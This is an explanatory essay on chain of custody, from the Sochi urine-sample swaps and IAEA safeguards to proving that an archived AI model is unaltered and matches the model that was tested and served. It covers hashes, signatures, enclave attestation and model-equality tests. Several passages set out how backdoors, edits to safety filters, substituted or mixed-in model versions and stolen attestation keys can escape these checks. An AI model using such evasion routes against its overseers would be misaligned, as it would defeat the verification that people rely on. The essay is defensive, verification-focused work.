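If the bottles were out for two hours on each of the 17 nights of the Games, and an inspector counted the stock once a day at a random hour, the chance of finding bottles missing at least once would be 1 − (22/24)¹⁷, or about 77 per cent. If the laboratory swapped samples on half of the nights, the chance would fall to about 51 per cent. Counting only between midnight and six would raise both figures considerably. A guard could lower them by delaying the inspector at the entrance while somebody put the bottles back, so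 inspectors should record any delay and treat a long one as a failed inspection.

### Opening a random share of the archive

Outsiders can also check for swaps later, by opening some of the stored bottles. Let *f* be the share of bottles whose contents somebody has swapped, and *s* the probability that a test detects a swap. A randomly chosen bottle then has a probability *fs* of revealing one. If inspectors open *n* bottles, the chance that at least one does is about

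1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

The table sets *f* at 4 per cent, which is realistic for Sochi because McLaren's list of 95 suspect samples is about 4.5 per cent of the 2,134 urine samples. The table's rates for the cap and salt tests come from the 127 bottles that had both. The cap test's rate is the share of bottles flagged by the salt test that the cap test also flagged, and the salt test's rate is calculated the same way from the bottles the cap test flagged.

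| Test | Swaps detected (*s*) | Chance of detection, 50 bottles | Chance of detection, 150 bottles | Bottles needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 87% | over 99% | 57 |
| Marks inside the cap | 77% | 79% | 99% | 74 |
| High salt | 40% | 55% | 91% | 143 |
| Weak test | 20% | 33% | 70% | 287 |

Examining 74 caps would take roughly 600 to 900 hours at the pace of Champod's team. Salt measurements are much quicker, so testing 143 samples would probably take less time than examining 74 caps. Inspectors could measure the salt first and examine the caps only where the result was suspicious, but they would miss most swaps that needed little salt.

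The formula treats *s* as an independent chance of detection for each bottle, but detection often depends on the method of swapping, which may be the same for every bottle. DNA tests cannot detect a swap that uses the athlete's own urine, even if inspectors open the whole archive. If there is an even chance that the custodian has found a way to leave no trace, the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 50 per cent. After the first few dozen bottles, adding a different kind of test may therefore be better than opening more bottles.

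Inspectors can also check a larger share of the samples that the custodian had a motive to change. Suppose the 36 bottles with multiple T marks were the only swaps among the 232 that Champod's team examined. If the test never missed a swap, opening 15 of the 232 at random would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors must still choose at random within the group, so that the custodian cannot predict which bottles will be safe to alter.

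An alarm from a random check would not be enough evidence to punish anyone. If 2.8 per cent of untouched bottles had multiple T marks, the upper limit calculated earlier, a draw of 50 bottles would produce an average of 1.3 false alarms and 1.5 real detections. Inspectors would need to follow up with other tests and a larger draw.

The custodian must have no part in choosing the bottles and no time to alter them. For example, WADA could draw the numbers once its inspectors are at the freezer. Opening a B bottle uses up urine and breaks the original seal. Spreading the draws over time limits this damage, because anyone who has swapped samples risks discovery each year. Testing twenty bottles a year for ten years would give even the weak test in the table an 80 per cent chance of finding a swap.

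Random checks would have worked even better against the false reports in Moscow, where the doped urine usually stayed in the bottle. The hidden results made up roughly 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the samples Russia tested each year. If a second laboratory detected nearly every drug, retesting only about 210 to 350 random samples a year would have given it a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. WADA would have had to take the samples without warning, before the FSB could open the bottles.

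### The rules from 2027

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars laboratories from being administered by, connected with or subject to a sports organisation, an anti-doping agency or a sports ministry. Each laboratory must also control its own budget, staff and reporting. A laboratory that took orders from a deputy sports minister would break this rule, and WADA could suspend its accreditation. But governments can still fund laboratories, and a director may find it hard to refuse a ministry that pays a large part of the budget.

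Other provisions deal with problems that arose in Moscow and Lausanne. WADA may inspect a laboratory unannounced and remove samples before giving notice. Requests for long-term storage, and the laboratory's confirmation of storage, must go through WADA's central database, which should prevent another dispute like the one over whether WADA had told Lausanne to keep the samples. Staff who suspect their director of misconduct must report it directly to WADA. This matters because insiders, not observers, exposed the Russian scheme.

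The rules for major events are weaker. WADA may place observers in the laboratory and submit planted samples, but it doesn't have to. Cameras are recommended only if the event organiser asks for them and "when justified". They cover the perimeter and the storeroom entrances, and the laboratory itself does the monitoring. This arrangement would probably have missed what Kudryavtsev carried in his coat pocket, and it would leave the footage with the laboratory that holds the samples.

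The article on storage requires a secure location and a continuous chain of custody. It does not require a second person to be present when someone enters the store, or different custodians for the A and B bottles. It also allows an anti-doping agency to store the samples it owns. A national agency could therefore hold urine from its own country's athletes, although its storage facility would need outside certification.

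WADA can also check the quality of a laboratory's work by having another laboratory reanalyse its samples. With randomly chosen samples, these exchanges could expose false negative reports like those in Moscow. But they are of little use for detecting swaps, because the samples no longer identify the athlete, so nobody could compare the urine with the original form or the athlete's DNA.

The standard's rules on keeping records are also weak. A laboratory has to keep a copy of its sample records, which stays with the laboratory, only until it disposes of the sample. It must keep data related to athletes' biological passports for ten years. The minimum requirement might therefore not preserve the evidence for another case like that of the four Russian rowers.

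### Storage by the International Testing Agency

In 2014, WADA's observers recommended that a competent national agency in the host country run the whole testing programme, which would have given RUSADA even more control. After Sochi, the IOC instead moved away from relying on the host country. It now delegates its programme to the International Testing Agency (ITA), a non-profit foundation in Lausanne that began work in 2018.

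The ITA also centrally stores samples from Olympic Games and, if other organisations choose to send them, samples from the months before the Games. According to ITA (2020), those organisations keep ownership of their samples and can order a retest at any time, while the IOC pays for transport and storage. A national agency that sends a sample away therefore keeps the right to order tests but no longer holds the bottle, so it cannot quietly replace or discard the sample.

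The custody records may have to last longer than the samples. According to the ITA, the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and CAS ruled on the retest on 18 September 2026. Few people who handled a bottle will remember it after ten years, so any dispute would depend heavily on what they wrote down at the time.

The ITA selects samples for retesting by risk rather than at random, using athletes' biological passports, intelligence and advice from laboratories. It used a similar approach for the Sochi samples, according to LawInSport's *The ITA is launching an extensive re-analysis program for the Sochi 2014*. This is a sensible way to find athletes who doped but a poor way to check custodians. A retest that looks only for drugs will not detect that someone replaced the original urine with clean urine, however many bottles the ITA opens.

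### Custody at Milano Cortina 2026

The 2026 Winter Games in Italy divided responsibility more widely than Sochi had. The ITA planned the tests and handled the results, the organising committee was responsible for the officers who collected the samples, and the accredited laboratory in Rome did the analysis. The ITA said the laboratory was independent of it and monitored by WADA. ITA (2026) reported that it collected 3,053 samples, including 2,180 of urine, and that all of them went to Rome before long-term storage in the ITA's own facility.

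The host country's laboratory therefore still received all the samples first. There is no sign that anyone in Rome misused this access, but a dishonest laboratory would have had the same opportunity as Rodchenkov on the night the bottles arrived. The ITA's store protects samples only once they reach it, so it cannot undo an earlier swap. Because the ITA runs the store, it keeps the evidence as well as choosing the tests and pursuing the cases, so an outside body needs to check the ITA too.

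By 1 April 2026 the ITA had not accused any athlete on the basis of these samples. This could mean that the athletes were clean, that they used drugs current tests miss, or that someone tampered with the samples. Favourable reports from observers don't show which explanation is right. For example, WADA's observers called the testing programme at the 2026 Paralympics "outstanding", according to the International Paralympic Committee (2026).

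### How nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspected state usually keeps the material, so the custodian is also the party under suspicion, as in Sochi.

The IAEA therefore uses seals to supplement its basic method, which is accounting. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors count and measure a random selection of items. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has had access between visits. A camera can record somebody approaching a container, and a seal can reveal an opening that the camera missed. For material that would be very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in closed casks, the IAEA uses two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

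The IAEA also controls the equipment it uses to detect tampering. It has long used metal seals whose caps have unique marks inside. Staff photograph these marks before use, and inspectors later return the seals to the agency for comparison. Champod had no such record for Berlinger's bottles. The agency's cameras have tamper-evident housings, and it reviews the images itself.

Visa applications gave the Moscow laboratory advance warning of inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency's model Additional Protocol of 1997 deals with this problem in nuclear inspections by requiring states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a new visit does not require a new application.

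A state can still refuse to cooperate, but doing so secretly is difficult. When Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, the agency knew which equipment was gone and could tell other governments. Nobody outside the Sochi laboratory could have noticed a missing recording.

Anti-doping authorities have one advantage over the IAEA because a courier can take a B bottle out of the country on the day the athlete fills it, whereas IAEA inspectors generally have to leave nuclear material with the state.

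## Proving that a stored AI model has not changed

A stored AI model is easier to move than nuclear material and easier to retest than a urine sample. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with access can copy these files exactly and run the copy repeatedly without using it up. A custodian cannot secretly alter the files if someone outside holds their cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the originals.

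A model snapshot, meaning the weights at one date and whatever is needed to run them, is worth keeping because later tests may find what earlier ones missed. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could find programming errors in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the same model could also find flaws in the mathematics of encryption algorithms.

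A model may also contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Someone who discovers the trigger years later needs the old model to find out whether the backdoor was there at release. But reading the stored weights would not show whether the custodian had edited them since. Google (2025) calls weights "uninspectable" and gives this as a reason for signing models.

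### From the files to a public record

The proof has five steps:

1. The archive computes a hash of each file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a value of 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated value.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree and the last value is its root. Changing any file changes the root.
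3. The developer signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key should be able to make it.
4. An outside timestamping service receives the signed root, adds the date and signs the result. It never sees the model, and the developer can no longer backdate the deposit.
5. The archive publishes the record in an append-only log, a public list whose operator can add entries but not remove them unnoticed. The log is itself a Merkle tree, so anyone who kept an earlier root can check that the current log still includes everything the earlier one did.

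A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to the archive and another to an examiner, so outsiders have to watch the log and compare the roots they receive.

The hash protects less strongly against a dishonest developer than against a dishonest custodian. A custodian who wants to replace a deposited file has to find a different file with the same hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256. A developer preparing the deposit can vary both a harmless file and a harmful one until some pair matches, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Neither attack is close to feasible, but hash functions tend to become vulnerable to the second kind first. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function.

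Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If each weight occupies four bytes, hashing a one-terabyte model at that speed would take a little over an hour, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte. Such delays are too long for companies that load models all day, so Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to graphics processors, which made it up to 269 times faster. An hour is acceptable for an archive that checks its files once a month.

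### A small example

Suppose a snapshot has four files and the hashes have only three digits. The combination of two hashes is the last three digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right hash. After the deposit, somebody alters the safety filter, the program that blocks harmful requests.

| | At deposit | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 412 | 412 |
| Weights, part 2 | 095 | 095 |
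| Safety filter | 733 | 519 |
| Configuration | 268 | 268 |
| First pair (the weights) | 901 | 901 |
| Second pair (filter and configuration) | 075 | 433 |
| Root | 228 | 734 |

At deposit, the second pair gives 3 × 733 + 7 × 268 = 4,075, or 075 keeping the last three digits, and the root is 3 × 901 + 7 × 75 = 3,228, or 228. The altered filter changes the second pair to 433 and the root to 734. An examiner can tell from the published root alone that something has changed, but needs the intermediate values to see that both weight files are intact and that the change is in the filter.

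The tree also lets someone verify one file without the others. A tester who receives the original filter needs only the configuration's hash, 268, and the first pair's value, 901, to recompute 228. The number of extra values needed grows slowly with the number of files or blocks. If an archive splits a one-terabyte model into a million blocks, checking one block takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

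A forger could find another file with the same three-digit hash in about a thousand attempts. Real hashes are secure because they are much longer and nobody knows a shortcut for finding a match.

### What to preserve besides the weights

The archive would have missed the altered filter if it had hashed only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this omission by modifying the templates and configuration files around a signed model. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature whenever the model runs prevents the attack.

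| Item | What it does | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | With the wrong one, the model receives gibberish |
| Configuration and templates | Describe the model's structure and the layout of a conversation | A different layout can change the answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The instructions may have suppressed or encouraged a behaviour |
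| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | They determine whether the public could reach a dangerous capability |
| Inference code and settings | Run the model and control how random its answers are | Different code can round numbers differently |
| Tools | Let the model search, run programs or use other services | Some capabilities depend on them |
| Evaluation logs | Record the original tests, answers and scores | They show whether a new result differs from the old one |

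Tools are the hardest item to preserve, since a web search in 2036 won't return the same pages as one in 2026. An archive can keep what the tools returned during the original tests, but a new test will need new searches. The hardware may also be hard to find by then.

The archive should also keep every compressed version that people used, because storing a compressed file takes little work compared with recreating it ten years later. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines, which gives the file a different hash from the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that none recorded the software environment that had produced the files. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files of four models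 from the published information, they could not reproduce the main type at all. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor.

Publishing the hash of a huge weight file reveals nothing useful about its contents. But a system prompt may be short enough for someone to guess its wording and confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash. The archive can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each short file before hashing it and keeping the number with the file.

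### Altered records, misused keys and missing files

A hash is useless as evidence if the custodian holds the only copy, because the custodian could replace both the model and the hash, and the two would still match. A second copy therefore has to be kept elsewhere, as with the Moscow database. A 32-byte hash fits in an email, so it is easier to send out than a database, but the archive has to send it on the day of deposit.

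Signatures have a similar weakness. They show only that somebody used the developer's key, and that person might be a thief or an employee with a motive to tamper. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at the technology company ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a partial remedy. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that is tied to a named person or computer process and lasts just long enough to sign one model. It records each signature in a public log, so a rogue insider can't sign in the company's name without leaving an entry, but somebody at the company still has to notice it.

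A hash can't restore a deleted file. A custodian with a damaging model may prefer to lose it and blame a failed disk, and the log would show only that the model once existed. An outside body can reduce this risk by regularly asking for randomly chosen blocks of the model, with the hashes that connect them to the root. The custodian can't answer from the hashes alone because the request is for the data itself. If the custodian has lost 1 per cent of the blocks, a request for 300 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing block.

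Spot checks are much worse at finding a small alteration. If one block in a million were altered, 300 checks would miss it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Liu and Tsai also found that the statistical test they used to tell tampering from harmless rounding missed a small, targeted edit to a compressed model. An archive therefore has to hash everything from time to time, and it should replace even slightly damaged blocks from another copy.

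### How signatures age

Most digital signatures rest on a mathematical problem that nobody can yet solve in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. RSA keys of 1024 bits were common in the 2000s, and a signature from then is now about as old as an archived model's signature might one day be.

In September 2026 researchers forged signatures for a 1024-bit RSA key without recovering it, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. Google DeepMind then had two AI agents repeat the attack on the same key. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the agents took 3.2 days and used 391 core-years of computing (one processor core running for 391 years), compared with 1,380 core-years in the earlier experiment.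 Better code and organisation accounted for most of the reduction. Factoring the key's modulus directly would have taken 500,000 to a million core-years.

The attacker first needs about four billion responses from the signing device, which would take 46 days at a thousand a second. An outsider would rarely get such access, but a custodian who runs the device could. The attacker can collect the responses before deciding what to forge, so a custodian could gather them while the key is in use and sign an altered record years later, even if the archive has since destroyed the key. DeepMind used only a software imitation of the signing device and a test problem with a known answer. The method as described does not work if the device hashes each message itself, so an archive should insist on a device that does.

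DeepMind also published a method for factoring many keys with less computation. A preparatory calculation, about as much work as breaking one 1024-bit key, would cut the computation for each further key by a factor of about 30. Breaking 100 keys this way would take as much computation as breaking about 4.3 separately. Nobody has implemented the method yet, so these figures are theoretical estimates.

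In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not disclose which methods were affected or exactly when they found the weaknesses. An archive therefore can't wait until a method is publicly broken to act, because someone else may already have made the same discovery in secret.

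Antipov adds that the US standards agency, NIST, no longer permits new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still allows people to check old ones. That is reasonable if independent evidence confirms the signature's date. Without such evidence, a 1024-bit signature dated 2010 could be a recent forgery.

### Renewing the timestamps

An archive can keep an old signature useful by adding a newer timestamp that covers it before the old method is broken. Suppose a developer signs a root with a 2048-bit RSA key in 2026 and has it timestamped. In 2027 a timestamping service uses a stronger method to timestamp the root, the old signature and the old timestamp together. If someone breaks 2048-bit RSA in 2032, they can forge a signature dated 2026, but they can't produce a 2027 timestamp that covers it. An examiner in 2040 starts with the newest timestamp and works backwards, checking that each older signature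 was still secure when the next timestamp was added.

This kind of renewal needs only the short records. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to reread every file, hash it with a new function and get a timestamp covering both the old and new hashes while the old function is still reliable. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, sets out both procedures.

The obvious choice for the stronger method is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But new methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using.

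On 30 November, Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA, one of the NIST signature standards. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The panel of cryptographers that reviewed the work still advised organisations to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics.

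An archive can follow that advice by signing each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, another NIST standard. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which the archive has to trust anyway. Its signatures can be as large as about 50 kilobytes, but that hardly matters because a whole model needs only one.

A snapshot deposited in 2026 and kept for ten years, the limit for retesting urine, would outlast all the current target dates for replacing vulnerable methods. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a NIST draft that would discourage these methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. The US and British authorities want to complete the change by the start of 2031, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant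 encryption* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December also included designing systems so that their owners can change algorithms easily. An archive needs that ability more than most systems do, because it may have to change methods several times.

### What companies sign today

Tools for the first steps already exist. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of file hashes with one signature over the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains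 that each entry pairs a hash with the file's location, so nobody can swap two files unnoticed.

NVIDIA signs all the models in its own catalogue this way, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, on signing models automatically as developers upload them. But a signature that nobody checks gives no more protection than the seals on the Sochi bottles did, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found in July 2026 that operators who download a model and put it into service still have to set up the signature check by hand.

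Companies built these tools mainly so that customers could check their downloads. Those customers usually trust the developer and worry about a thief or a compromised website, but an archive for retesting also has to guard against the developer. The OpenSSF format lets a company sign with its own key and without an outside log. This is enough for customers, but it would let the company replace a model and sign the replacement. An archive should therefore require the outside timestamp and the public log.

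### Promises and legal duties to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This could be much longer than the ten years that apply in sport. But Anthropic is both the developer and the custodian, and the commitment does not provide for an outside copy, a published hash or independent retesting. It also covers only the weights, not the filters, prompts and tools around them, and offers no protection if the company fails.

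The law mostly requires documentation from developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including their testing and its results. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to keeping that documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after a model reaches the market. Neither the Act nor the code requires them to keep the model. The European Commission can request access to a model under the Act and evaluate it, but this power is of little use if the developer has deleted the weights. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes, but it does not prohibit them from deleting the weights.

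Documents can be good evidence, as the Moscow records were against the four rowers. But they cover only the questions that testers asked at the time, and the purpose of keeping a snapshot is to let testers ask new ones later.

The European code may even encourage deletion. Companies that sign it must protect the weights of their most capable models until they publish or securely delete them, so a company can end an expensive duty by destroying the evidence. Requiring companies to keep the model itself for a minimum period would remove that option, at least for models whose risks justified the cost.

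### Keeping copies without helping thieves

The weights must be kept secure because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safety filters or retrain it to ignore its limits, and nobody can take the copy back. Each extra copy makes the archive less likely to lose the model but gives thieves another target.

The archive can ease the conflict by encrypting the model, storing copies with several custodians and dividing the key into five shares, so that any three shares can rebuild the key but any two reveal nothing about it. The table compares the options, assuming for illustration that each copy or share has a 5 per cent chance of loss and a 2 per cent chance of theft over ten years, and that these events are all independent.

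| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One unencrypted copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three unencrypted copies | 0.01% | 6% |
| Three encrypted copies, key in five shares | 0.13% | Under 0.01% |

The last arrangement is far better on both counts than a single copy. The real figures would be worse, because custodians may use the same software or answer to the same government. The model is also exposed whenever somebody decrypts it for a test, so testing should happen on isolated machines with more than one custodian present.

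Renewal can keep timestamps valid, but it can't keep a stolen file secret. If a thief copies the encrypted file in 2027 and somebody breaks the encryption in 2040, nothing the archive does in between will help. According to ABC News, the National Security Agency has warned that US adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. The archive should therefore keep even the encrypted copies offline and deliver the key shares by hand, because a network's encryption may be broken before the file's.

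Outside custodians can check an encrypted copy against its own hash without being able to read it. They can't tell from that hash whether the file contains the right model, so somebody has to confirm that before the archive encrypts it.

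## Proving that the stored AI model is the one tested and released

Hashes and outside copies can prove that nobody has changed a model since its developer deposited it, but not that the developer deposited the right one. At Sochi, the DNA in most suspect samples matched the athlete because the clean urine was the athlete's own, given on another day. A developer could likewise deposit a safer or weaker version of its own model instead of the one people used, and every later hash check would succeed.

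An archive therefore has to link the stored files both to the model that testers examined and to the model that the public used.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, announced in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

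Meta released a different version from the one that earned the score. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the tested version was a chat-optimised one that "also performs well on LMArena". Both statements appear in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

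LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the ranked version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena also added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had disclosed that the score of 1417 came from an experimental version, so this was not a secret swap. But if Meta had archived the released weights, their hash would have been correct even though the score came from a different version. Someone who retested the archived model in 2035 and got a much lower score could not tell whether the original test was wrong or the model was different.

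Developers may also test many versions and report only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that one leading laboratory had tested 27 private versions on the same leaderboard and published the top scorer. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck alone would put the best score, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. An archive should therefore record the hash of every version that outsiders tested, including those the developer never released.

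### Why a model's name is not enough

Most safety reports identify the tested model by name, but companies often change which model the name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also request, but some of its results were the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the safety report.

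OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not link these names to the dated versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so they may have missed better records that the companies keep internally. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. These limits matter little for the main finding, because a public method of verification would have to appear in public information.

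Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall rightly take this as proof that fixed versions are practical. They also argue that an evaluator can use the hash to confirm that the model is unchanged, but a remote customer sees only the hash Replicate reports and cannot compute it from the files.

### Recording the hash during the test

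The most direct way to link the stored model to the tested one is to compute the hash of its files at the time of the test. The evaluator watches the developer load the files, computes their hash, runs the test and signs a record of the hash, the questions and the scores. The archive later accepts only files with the same hash.

This fails if the developer's machine hashes one set of files and runs another. The evaluator needs either control of the machine or evidence from its hardware about what it is running. Some processors can provide this evidence through a secure enclave, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The processor hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.

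Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to link a test to later use of the model:

1. The enclave starts and proves which software it is running.
2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes to the score. The record goes into a public log.
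4. When the model enters service, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the logged one.
5. Each answer to a user comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model.

An archive could compare its own files with the same log entry, which would connect the test, the public service and the deposit.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion weights in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. The paper's figure for the extra cost, 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, leaves out the enclave. At the paper's prices of $5.80 and $0.12 for 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

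Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which avoid most of this slowdown. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that using such an enclave reduced a processor's output by 15 per cent when it handled a single request, but by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once.

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported testing Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside such an enclave. Google kept the model's weights secret, and the evaluators, who included the non-profit institute AVERI, kept their questions secret. Normally one side has to trust the other, because a developer who sees the questions might train on them.

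The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Google did not rewrite all of its proprietary code in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, and the test ran in Google's cloud. The procedure did not compare the weights in the enclave with those used to serve Google's customers, so Google could in principle have supplied a different version. The trial is good evidence that both sides can keep their secrets, but much weaker evidence of which model the evaluators tested.

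Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With the stolen keys, an attacker could pass NVIDIA's checks while running a model outside any enclave. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a small risk for a customer worried about remote hackers, but a developer who runs its own data centre has that access. An evaluator who suspects the developer should therefore run the enclave somewhere other than the developer's premises.

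For the public service, the operator can build the check into the start-up software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and refuses to load files that do not match. Companies that compress a model before using it need a separate hash for the compressed version, or a way to tell legitimate compression from tampering. The tampering test that Liu and Tsai used missed a small, targeted edit, but it detected every model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had changed.

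### Comparing the answers of two models

If a company won't provide attestation, an outsider can compare the answers of its public service with those of the stored model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both, many times over, and count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. They then calculate

distance = (average match within the first model's answers) + (average match within the second's) − 2 × (average match between the two)

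Suppose two answers from the stored model match in 12 positions on average, two from the public service also match in 12, and one from each match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the models were the same, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be about zero. To judge whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the distance is at least 6.

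With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for compressed or watermarked models and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove dishonesty, because a company may have changed a setting or made a mistake, but some services' answers differed from the original model's as much as an entirely different model's would have.

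The method always detected a switch between unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3 from Llama 3.1, at the same size, only 76 per cent of the time. An archive most needs to detect switches between similar models, because a developer who wanted to hide something would probably deposit a closely related version.

Substitution is even harder to detect when a company mixes answers from the genuine model with answers from another. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model supplied only 20 per cent of the answers, the same kind of test did no better than chance. They also point out that a company could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Checking the probabilities a model assigns to each token works better than comparing text, but few companies reveal these probabilities.

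Honest companies also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that is mostly unaffected by such choices. It flagged a different underlying model 78 per cent of the time, but a small temperature change in the same model only 8 per cent of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. Once the researchers allowed for honest differences in settings, two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a 10 per cent substitution in 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm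 rate was no more than 7 per cent for any of 26 honest services.

*API-TAIL* also failed in a case especially relevant to archives, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected a 10 per cent substitution and detected a 25 per cent one only 7 per cent of the time.

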